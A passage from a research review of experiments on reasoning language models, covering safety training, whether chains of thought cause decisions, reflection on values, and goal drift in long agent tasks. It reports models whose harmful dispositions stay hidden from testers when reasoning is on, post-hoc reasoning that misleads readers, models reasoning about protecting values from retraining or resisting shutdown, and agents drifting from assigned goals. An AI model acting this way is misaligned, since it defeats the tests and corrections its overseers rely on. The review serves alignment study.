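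Mao and colleagues had models correct the faulty steps in their own reasoning, then trained them on the result. For Qwen3-32B, the average rate of unsafe answers across five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on mathematics, science and programming fell by less than one point. In one version, the training text kept the faulty reasoning and added a self-check after it. Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers on the jailbreak benchmark was 8% when it learned only from the self-check and the answer, and 22% when it also learned from the faulty reasoning.

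These results fit the point that training shapes reasoning only about questions that come up in training. None of the 1,000 worked problems required s1.1-7B to decide whether to refuse a request, and Yong and Bach found none of the model's usual excuses in them. Someone who had read all the problems would not have predicted what the model wrote about harmful requests.

### Training models to reason over written rules

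Developers had already tried to use reasoning to make models safer. In 2024, Guan and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first method to align reasoning models with specially prepared chains of thought. The method was based on the observation that a capable reasoning model gives safer answers when the relevant policy is in its context, but including every policy in every conversation takes up a lot of space.

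*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the steps of deliberative alignment. A developer gives a reasoning model a prompt and the written policies relevant to that prompt, and the model produces a chain of thought and a response. The developer then trains a model to produce the same chain of thought and response from the prompt alone. If this works, the model learns to recall and apply the right rule without having the policies in its context. The trained model may be the one that wrote the examples, as in Guan and colleagues' work, or a different one.

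*SIGMA* (2026) trains models on a written specification in a similar way and tests them with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning off made the trained model behave worse on two or three of four alignment benchmarks, and it made a bigger difference than it did in the original model. So some of the training's effect depended on reasoning, but not all of it, because the trained model still did better than the original when neither could reason. In its chains of thought, the original model wrote mostly about how to phrase a response, while one trained version discussed particular sections of the specification and another discussed the ethical issues.

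Two other studies removed parts of the reasoning from the training examples. This changes the model's weights, so it is weaker evidence about deliberation itself. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) taught models to understand the problem, assess whether it was harmful, and then reason accordingly. Models trained without the harm assessment were much less safe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the reasoning from examples of refusals but kept the refusals. The resulting Qwen3 models gave more harmful responses, and the 4-billion-parameter version's score on reasoning problems also fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Showing a model that it should refuse seems to work less well than also showing it why, although the damage to the model's general reasoning may account for some of this.

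Developers can also supply the rules at the time of use. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models generally follow written specifications better than models without reasoning. It also proposes introducing the rules in stages. The model first reasons about being helpful, then revises its reasoning in light of the safety rules, and finally checks the result against the full specification. This reduced safety violations with little extra text.

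### Whether thinking changes the decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* whether any of this reasoning is deliberation, in the sense that the model could have decided differently. They tested four open models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. A good model should refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so refusing everything doesn't count as success.

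The experiment sampled 32 answers to each prompt from each model, with and without reasoning, and recorded whether most were refusals. Reasoning didn't change that result for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it did, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more willing to answer both types, and GPT-OSS-20B became more inclined to refuse. This matches the contrast between Qwen and GPT-OSS in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. Reasoning seems to change how cautious a model is without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

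The outcome was also largely predictable from the model's activations at the first token of its chain of thought. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations. Given a random refusal and a random compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations and not in the text.

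Predictability alone doesn't show that the thinking is idle. If a model reliably reasons from a certain kind of request to a refusal, a probe that detects the kind of request will predict the refusal, even if the reasoning does all the work. Ri and colleagues therefore cut chains of thought short and had the model answer from that point eight times. If *q* is the share of those answers that are refusals, they measured how unsettled the outcome still was by

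4*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. After only a fifth of the chain of thought, the average was below 0.2. A single prompt would score about 0.19 if the model gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time. (An average this low could also hide a minority of prompts on which the model was still undecided.)

They also looked for changes of direction, where the text shifts from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of chains of thought contained at least one. Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it, and found that 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect on the answer. About three quarters happened when the outcome was already at least 95% settled. The changes that did have a significant effect nearly always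 pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested. These models therefore sometimes change direction in a way that affects the answer, but this is uncommon.

In the same study, Ri and colleagues got less encouraging results from safety training than Yong and Bach or Mao and colleagues did, partly because they used harder harmful prompts and counted needless refusals. They trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, the dataset from which Yong and Bach took their 50 examples. Harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. A model that has learned to refuse more often will pass a test made up only of harmful requests, whether or not its reasoning has improved. Training GPT-OSS-20B on the same data raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%.

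All four models are moderately sized, and refusal is an unusually easy decision. Ri and colleagues mention earlier findings that a model's final answer is often readable at the start of its reasoning when the question is easy, but much less so when it is hard. A question about what the model's own goal means seems closer to a hard question.

### Stated values and the advice a model gives

Testing whether models act on the values they express requires a different measure. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) assembled 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each one, a model rated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The model then wrote its advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of structured reasoning. A second model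 judged which values the advice promoted.

The table shows how closely the ratings agree with the advice in 500 of the situations, using an F1 score averaged over the three possible ratings. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random ratings score about 0.3.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
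| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

With reasoning, three models gave advice that was further from their stated values, while Gemini's advice was slightly closer. The differences are small compared with the gap between any of these scores and 1. In GPT-4o, values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training taught the model which values are acceptable to express to a user.

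They also tried to repair the mismatch. Revising GPT-4o's reasoning to fit its stated values raised agreement only from 0.432 to 0.444. Rewriting only the advice raised it from 0.451 to as much as 0.577. In blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten advice to the original more often than not.

This resembles the behavior of the students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and bought it anyway, but the study's comparison may be unfair to reasoning. The models rated the values without first going through the four steps. If reasoning gives a model a better view of someone's problem, its advice should depart from its first ratings, but the score counts any departure as failure. The judging model also agreed with human annotators only moderately well, and every "action" in the study was a piece of advice. The study gives little reason to expect that asking a model to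 deliberate will make it act on the values it states, but it doesn't show that deliberation makes its advice worse.

### A disposition that reasoning hides

The experiments described so far used models roughly as their developers left them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately changed a model's dispositions and then checked whether its answers showed the change. "Drift" here means a change caused by further training, not the gradual departure from a goal that can happen over many steps of a task.

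Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with answers. One copy trained only on correct answers, while a fixed share of the answers in the other copies' data was subtly harmful. He then asked each copy 180 questions, unrelated to medicine, to test whether it would turn down chances to gain more resources, access or independence than its task required. Drift is how much less often, in percentage points, a copy turned down these chances than the copy trained only on correct answers did.

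| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Drift with reasoning off | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but differed from it by 30 points when reasoning was off. It also gave harmful answers to only 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned, compared with 42% when it didn't.

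In another experiment, Kaplan limited how long the models could reason before answering:

| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 75% harmful | 21 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Drift, 100% harmful | 40 | 20 | 16 | 17 |

At 75% harmful, drift fell from 21 points to 5 after 256 tokens, which is a few sentences, and most of the time the model hadn't finished reasoning when Kaplan cut it off. (The 21 points here and the 30 in the previous table come from different runs of the same copy without reasoning. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but both figures are far above 5.)

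Reasoning changed the model's answers but not its weights. The same model that behaved well after 256 tokens of reasoning drifted by 21 points without them, and the drift came back whenever the reasoning was off. Activations recorded before any reasoning were consistent with this. On a published measure of power-seeking, the 75% copy had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful one. This measure is sensitive but not very specific, since training on correct advice alone also moved it a long way. A customer who shortened the reasoning to save money could therefore expose a disposition that the developer's tests had missed.

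Reasoning hid the drift from testers, but the model did not seem to be concealing anything on purpose. In the 75% copy, only 6 of 349 replies contained bad reasoning followed by a good answer.

Kaplan considers three explanations, and more than one may be true. The training data contained questions and answers with no reasoning between them, so it may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Deliberation may also restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Some of the effect may be an artefact of the scale. Reasoning raised the scores of every copy, including the one trained on correct advice, and scores near the top have less room to differ. This artefact can't account for a gap as large as 30 points.

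To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated empty sentence. In this run the 75% copy drifted by 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler, and 5 with its own reasoning. The difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons, so it may be partly noise. If it is real, some of the reduction in drift comes from having a reasoning phase at all, and the rest depends on what the model writes.

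If deliberation restores older training, that is good news for Anthropic's hope that reflection will stabilize a model's values. But if the harmful training never reached the model's reasoning, the protection may disappear once someone trains a model on harmful answers with harmful reasoning attached, an experiment Kaplan suggests. The word "hides" also favors one interpretation, because it implies that the direct answer shows the model's real disposition. One could equally say that the model has one disposition when it answers at once and another when it thinks first, and that the training changed the first much more. The choice between these interpretations makes little difference for prediction. Passing a test in one setting doesn't show that the model would pass in the other, and with 90% harmful training data, the drift appeared even with full reasoning. The study used two small models,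 and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't reason before it answers, so the evidence that reasoning hides drift comes from a single model.

### Whether the written reasoning caused the answer

Turning reasoning on adds an argument to the context, but it also gives the model more computation before it answers and puts it in a mode that its developer trained separately. As Kaplan's dots illustrate, an effect of the reasoning phase may not come from the content of the reasoning.

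Several experiments suggest that a model can settle on an action before it writes the argument for it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. Using a probe on the activations, the researchers could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The chain of thought often went on to justify the new choice, so someone who read only that text would have mistaken the justification for the cause.

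A simpler check is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, the model wasn't relying on that text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced models' reasoning with an ellipsis, or planted a mistake in it that implied the opposite answer. The models often kept their original answers, so in this sense their reasoning came after the fact.

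But tampering can also have a very large effect. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested a model that chooses movements from what it sees. When the experimenters replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed text, its navigation score fell from 72.1% to 11.8%, because it followed the text even when it contradicted what the model saw. A further test made it unlikely that the model was only copying words such as "right". On a path-planning task, the average error grew only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, so a single model may depend on its reasoning much more for some decisions than for others.

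Explanations can also form during reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave an incorrect reason for intervening. At the end of the reasoning, the model's activations matched the stated reason in 40% of these cases and the correct one in 20%. Before the reasoning, the stated reason had no such lead. The pattern was weaker in a version trained for accuracy, whose activations matched the stated reason about half the time both before and after reasoning. These results concern the explanation, and a model could have chosen its action before the explanation formed.

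Results also depend on how experimenters alter the chain of thought. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that text inserted by an experimenter has smaller and less stable effects on decisions than text the model produces when it regenerates the passage itself. An experiment that inserts sentences and sees no change may therefore underestimate the effect of the model's own sentences. This counts in favour of Yong and Bach's rewritten sentences and Ri and colleagues' shortened chains of thought, since the model wrote all the text in both. Macar and colleagues also found that a hint in the prompt can influence a decision without the model ever mentioning it. The hint affects the reasoning gradually, and its influence persists even after the experimenters remove it. The written reasoning then carries the hint's influence, but a reader can't tell from it that the hint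 was the cause.

These experiments end once the model has answered, even when the reasoning text clearly caused the answer. None of the studies stored a conclusion and checked whether a later instance acted on it. They also don't show whether a model that reasoned its way to an unusual answer would keep working toward the outcome it had argued for, which would distinguish a new goal from a single odd decision. To test this, an experimenter would have to leave the conclusion where the model could read it again and give the model more work.

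## Experiments that ask models to examine their preferences

Few researchers have asked a model to examine its preferences and then checked whether those preferences changed. Deciding whether to refuse a request doesn't require this kind of examination, since a model can do it without thinking about its own goals. In an early attempt, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether an AI system's alignment has to be reflectively stable before people can safely hand research over to it. They described how ordinary planning could lead an agent to drop a goal that its developers wanted it to keep, and tested parts of the idea, mainly on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

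### When to reconsider a plan

An agent on a long task can keep its aims in a list that runs from the most general to the most immediate. Lucassen and colleagues call such a list a planning stack. The payroll agent's stack might be:

1. Do what the customer asks.
2. Make the payroll software correct.
3. Update the tax calculation.
4. Type in this year's tax rates by hand.

While typing, the agent discovers that the tax office publishes the rates as a file. It should now drop the fourth item and import the file. Lucassen and colleagues call this stepping back, and they propose the counterfactual priority change criterion for deciding when to do it. The agent should step back if planning again from at least one item on the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. It wastes time working out the same plan again if it steps back too early, or following a plan it will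 abandon if it steps back too late.

The rule also applies to the first item in the stack. Suppose the customer has told the agent to leave an overtime error until next month, and that the agent, if it ever examined the first item, would conclude that it follows customers' instructions only because this usually gets people paid correctly. Planning again from the top would then lead it to fix the overtime error today instead of typing in tax rates. Because the action would change, the rule requires the agent to reopen the first item, and once it does, it stops following the instruction.

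This only happens if the agent has a goal that it would abandon on inspection, and the argument gives no reason to expect one. An agent that judges every change by its present goal might have none. The rule also ignores an unstable goal as long as its replacement would lead to the same next step. Finally, the published pseudocode always keeps at least the first item fixed during replanning, so an agent that followed it literally would never replace that item.

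Lucassen and colleagues don't expect real agents to follow the rule exactly, because replanning from every level before every action would be slow. They predict that agents will come closer to it as they become more capable. But an agent that saves effort might well skip replanning from the top of the stack, where it takes the most work and seldom changes the next step.

### Quadratic equations, slot machines and playing cards

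One experiment tested whether models step back when the criterion for doing so is met. The researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring first and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They cut each solution into 50-character pieces and asked the model at each cut whether it should change its approach. They used GPT-4 to find where the model had actually switched. On artificial test cases, GPT-4 located the switch with 98.5% accuracy.

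A model that followed the rule perfectly would always say "change" at the switching point and never elsewhere. GPT-4 came somewhat closer to this pattern, because it became more likely to recommend a change just before it made one. GPT-3.5-turbo showed almost the opposite pattern. Lucassen and colleagues compared the models by the shape of their curves because they had no numerical measure of fit. Different wordings of the question also gave substantially different answers, and they had to pick a wording arbitrarily. They intended to use only equations that don't factor, but both of the examples they print do. One reduces to *x*² − 16*x* + 39 = 0, or (*x* − 13)(*x* − 3) = 0, so a model working on it had no reason to switch.

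Another experiment used a three-armed bandit, a game like a row of three slot machines. The payouts varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150, and the model had to find the best machine by trying them. Lucassen and colleagues tested four models with several sets of instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst throughout, no GPT-4 version was consistently best, and none of the models reliably settled on the best machine. Some kept choosing the first machine they tried until the researchers changed the prompt to encourage exploration. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo did better when they answered immediately than when they reasoned first. The data didn't allow statistical tests, and the game measures how well a model changes its mind about how to reach a goal, not whether it changes the goal itself.

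The remaining experiment came closest to reflection on preferences. It used cards from Dominion, a game in which players build a deck. The researchers picked six cards at random and asked the model which card it would rather have from each pair. Sometimes the answers formed a cycle, such as preferring Village to Smithy, Smithy to Market, and Market to Village. Someone with these preferences can lose money indefinitely by paying a little for each trade and ending up with the card they started with. The researchers showed the model one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle.

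Over 50 sets of cards, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also always chose to remove the cycle, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it. Half the wordings were about keeping the cycle and half about removing it, so a tendency to answer yes doesn't explain GPT-4's result. Both models' choices mostly reflected the basic values of the cards. When one card was strictly better than another, GPT-4 always chose it, and GPT-3.5-turbo's worst result was 89 out of 100.

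Lucassen and colleagues conclude that preference instability increases with capability, because the more capable model was more willing to revise its preferences. But by the other measure, the number of cycles, GPT-4 was more stable. They acknowledge that the falling number of cycles is hard to interpret, since it could mean that models are approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or that they are moving toward resisting correction.

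Correcting preferences about cards is weak evidence about how a model would treat deeper values. A Dominion player wants cards in order to win, so a cyclic preference among them is a mistake about how to win, and an agent would want to correct it even if its goal of winning stayed the same. GPT-4 also gave up nothing by agreeing, and its training data probably contained many statements that cyclic preferences are irrational, whereas a conflict between honesty and kindness has no standard answer. The experiment also ended when the model agreed to the change, so it did not test whether the model's later card choices were more consistent.

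### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Newer models can repeatedly revise a written statement of their values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for editing their own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It then adopted the draft, revised it or declared that it was finished. Stroganov told the models to improve themselves, to make themselves happier, or to do whatever they liked, and ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs.

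Every model listed honesty, clarity and curiosity among its values in most of its runs, from the first version and usually through the last. No model gave itself deception, manipulation or power-seeking as a value. Stroganov found less stability when tracking keywords. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point stopped using words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had used earlier.

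Some of this persistence is to be expected, because each version started from the previous version's text and a message from the model about what it had changed. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to any other model's answers. When rewriting their prompts, the models seem mostly to have written down what they would have said anyway.

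The models differed most in whether they ever stopped revising their prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine, and when Stroganov let another of its runs continue, it reached 101 versions. To test whether the changes had any effect, he had each model answer one of its own test questions under an old prompt and under its replacement. The same model then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced it. Stroganov counted the verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

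| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described one of its revisions as a remarkable evolution, but it had mostly swapped adjectives. It could not reliably distinguish the quality of the answers produced by any of its 20 sampled revisions. A model can therefore report a large change in itself that makes no visible difference to its work. However, GPT-4o was asked to judge which answer was better, and two equally good answers may still reflect different values. The experiment included no outside test of behaviour.

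One of Claude Sonnet's happiness runs looks like a small case of value systematization. Its prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt didn't mention helpfulness. The model reported no loss of ability in its own tests, as expected if its weights make it helpful without being told. Overall, 31% of prompts mentioned the user when Stroganov asked for happiness, compared with 99% when he asked for improvement. The instruction strongly shaped what the models wrote, so the happiness prompts should not be read as conclusions the models reached independently.

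Revised values seem to affect agents' work in at least one setting. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different written values and compared their performance on a programming benchmark. When the agents could rewrite their values at every iteration, the differences in performance shrank to roughly a third. Agents that started with "openness" had done well without rewriting but did worse with it, while agents that started with "conservation" did better. Rewriting therefore weakened the influence of the assigned values. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the agents arrived at similar values or just made their statements vaguer.

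A model's beliefs about what it is might matter as much as its values. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained copies of five open models on plain statements that identified "I" with one of five things: the weights, the running process, the model's lineage, its preferences or its goals. The statements expressed no wish to preserve anything. Afterwards, each copy was more likely to resist ending whatever it had learned to identify with, while its attitude to the other four hardly changed. A model that decided during reflection that it *is* its goals might similarly become more protective of them. But Hao and Ho trained the belief into the weights, and they measured what the models said they would choose. Nobody has shown that a belief reached by reasoning and stored only in the context would have the same effect.

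An independent guide called *Claude's Constitution* describes a test in which Anthropic had four Claude models each read the whole constitution and answer 25 times whether they endorsed it and what they would change. Claude Mythos Preview opened with "yes" all 25 times. The models' agreement was to be expected because they were trained on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The test also included no measurement beforehand, so it can't show whether thinking about the document changed anything.

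### How steady the answers are to begin with

To tell whether reflection changed a model's values, an experimenter needs to know how much the model's answers vary without reflection. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) measured this variation in nine recent models acting as agents. In one scenario, a chemical plant is leaking and the agent must decide whether to intervene before the lawyers finish their review. In another, the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks what data it collects, and the agent can answer or send a link to the privacy policy. Both choices in each scenario are defensible, so the researchers scored only whether each model was consistent.

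They wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same, and at five levels of seriousness. With 100 trials of each combination, they measured four properties:

- *Stability*: rewording doesn't change how often the model acts.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, the rate moves in one direction or stays put.
- *Decisiveness*: the rate is far from one half.
- *Pareto viability*: when new information makes everyone concerned prefer one option, and those in charge permit it, the model takes that option.

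Each property scores at most 1. The overall score is their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, so a complete failure on one gives a score of zero. Here are five of the nine models:

| Model | Chemical leak | Customer data | Expensive plan | Largest shift from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
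| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

The last column gives the worst case for each model. At one level of seriousness in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another.

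The models were consistent in some respects. Higher stakes generally moved verdicts in one direction, and only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. On customer data, Claude Sonnet disclosed the details nearly every time, while Kimi followed the company's preference for a link 85% to 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet's firmness was also a drawback, because it kept disclosing details even after the legal team said they contained errors and the customer asked for the link.

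The decisiveness score probably makes some models look more random than they are. It is based on 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate averaged over all five wordings. A model that always acts under two wordings and never under the other three has *p* = 0.4 and scores only 0.04, even though the wording fully determines its choice. Libert and colleagues suggest that language-model agents may not be the kind of thing that can meaningfully be aligned. Three forced-choice scenarios are too few to support that, and Libert and colleagues themselves leave open whether a steady policy underlies the variation.

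The result is still a serious problem for studies of reflection. An experimenter can ask a question in the same words before and after a long self-examination, but the self-examination adds thousands of words to the context ahead of it the second time. If a harmless rewording can move a verdict by 50 points, those added words might move it too, whatever they are about.

### What a decisive experiment needs

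Herd set an informal session with Claude Opus 4.1 in a hypothetical future and ran it only once, so that he couldn't pick the most striking result. This anecdote is useful for suggesting what to test, but he measured nothing before or after the session, and his prodding makes it hard to separate the model's conclusions from his own. He proposes turning the procedure into an experiment, with scripted questions or a second model that supplies philosophical challenges, and measuring changes in both stated beliefs and behaviour.

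Such an experiment would first measure how inconsistent the model ordinarily is. Suppose the payroll agent reports a faulty test in 62% of runs after examining its goals and in 55% after talking about something else. With 500 runs of each kind, the seven-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so it would appear to be a real effect. But if all the runs used one wording, the difference might disappear or reverse under another. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the comparison over many wordings and many separate self-examinations, and count each wording and each self-examination, rather than each answer, as one piece of evidence.

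The figure of 55% comes from a control conversation, which should be as long and demanding as the self-examination but about a subject such as the history of tax law. The experiment could follow the design of a study of people, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which had 200 adults give advice on a dilemma and complete a values questionnaire in each of three phases. The groups differed only in the middle phase, when some participants discussed the dilemma with a chatbot before giving advice and the rest read a fixed AI-written response to it. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the conversation and not merely from reading AI text. The comparison can be cleaner with a language model than with people because the experimenter can start both conversations from identical copies of the model.

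Ordinary conversation may change models' values very little. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters with assigned values through repeated conversations. Even on the strict measure, only 6.4% of the least steady model's characters changed values. That figure may be too low because the study compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which included those two.

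The experiment also has to measure what the model does. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that stated preferences matched behaviour fairly well in some models and conditions, but that the answers changed when the set-up changed slightly. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes tests in which models didn't produce better work for outcomes they said they preferred, although telling a model that it was "world-class" improved its essays and grant abstracts. Models have also sometimes reasoned about protecting their values from retraining, so a model might have a motive to misreport its values. A better measure is a task in which the old goal and the new one require different actions. If the payroll agent concludes that it should serve the people on the payroll, the experiment should later give it a chance to round up their overtime against its instructions, in a setting that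 doesn't mention the earlier discussion.

Finally, the experimenter should test the model again later. One group of instances would start with only the notes from the self-examination, another with notes from the control conversation, and a third with none. *Layered Mutability* (2026) has a design that also tests whether a change can be reversed. It changes an agent's written description of itself, lets the agent build up memories under the new description, and then restores the original description while keeping the memories. For the payroll agent, the experimenter would restore its original statement of goals and leave its other notes in place. If the agent still rounded up the overtime, restoring the stated goal would not have been enough to undo the change. The experimenter could then delete the notes as well, and if the original behaviour came back, the change had been stored in them.

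## Experiments on long tasks and long conversations

As an agent works for hours, its context fills with its own reflections, tool results, messages from other people and a record of everything it has done. All of this can influence its next action, even though its weights stay fixed. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from the assigned goal over a long task. They have measured fairly precisely when it happens, but its causes are harder to establish.

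### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months of trading, the agent received new prices and a budget, and used tools to look up and trade shares. Shares that served one goal didn't serve the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

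Messages in the agent's context then favoured the other goal. An agent with the goal of cutting emissions might read that rival funds were earning more, or receive an email from an investor complaining about returns. If it began to buy the wrong shares, it read news praising the fund's new direction. Other messages contained unrelated technical questions to distract it. None of the messages instructed the agent to change its goal.

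Arike and colleagues compared each agent with the same model working without this pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure − share spent on it with pressure

If an agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative result counts as 0.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all of them drifted within 30 steps. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should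 completely ignore the other.

Some of this drift probably reveals motives the models already had. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train for. Some of the drift may also be reasonable interpretation. If clients write to a fund manager objecting to polluting companies, the manager learns something about what they want, and a prompt with only the instruction to "maximise profits" doesn't require the manager to ignore them.

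A harder version of the task required the agent to change course by itself. It had to maximise profit until the company's assets reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions, its real goal from the start. Nobody told it when the company had reached the target, so it had to check. This version tested for intrinsification, a failure in which a system comes to treat a means as an end. Arike and colleagues added a second score for drift through inaction, meaning the agent's failure to sell the high-emission shares it had bought in the first phase.

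Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched well even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never drifted in what it bought, though it sometimes kept a few of the old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All the models drifted more after a longer first phase. Their drift came more from keeping old shares than from buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right shares but kept more and more of the wrong ones.

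### Taking over another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. They used a clearer prompt and a score based on the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total money

The score is 0 when all the money is in the right shares and 1 when all of it is in the wrong ones. An agent that drifts and then recovers can return to 0.

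Under pressure alone, the newer models barely drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before. Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps under pressure and gave its record to a newer model, which continued for ten more steps as if the record were its own. Another test used a record in which GPT-4o mini had cut emissions for 32 steps and then failed to switch properly to profit. In a third test, each model followed the profit goal for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal.

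| Model | Continues a record that drifted under pressure | Continues a record with a failed switch | Has its own goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | returns to the assigned goal | returns to the assigned goal | adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | returns to the assigned goal | doesn't fully recover in every run | adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | usually names the right goal but pursues it poorly | doesn't fully recover in every run | adopts the new goal |
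| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | usually names the right goal but pursues it poorly | doesn't fully recover in every run | adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | continues the drift | doesn't fully recover in every run | adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | continues the drift | doesn't fully recover in every run | keeps the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off also kept its old goal after the reversal. With reasoning on, it noticed the new goal, and in one run it wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Both conditions used the same model and the same kind of record, so this is good evidence that deliberation can return an agent to its assigned goal.

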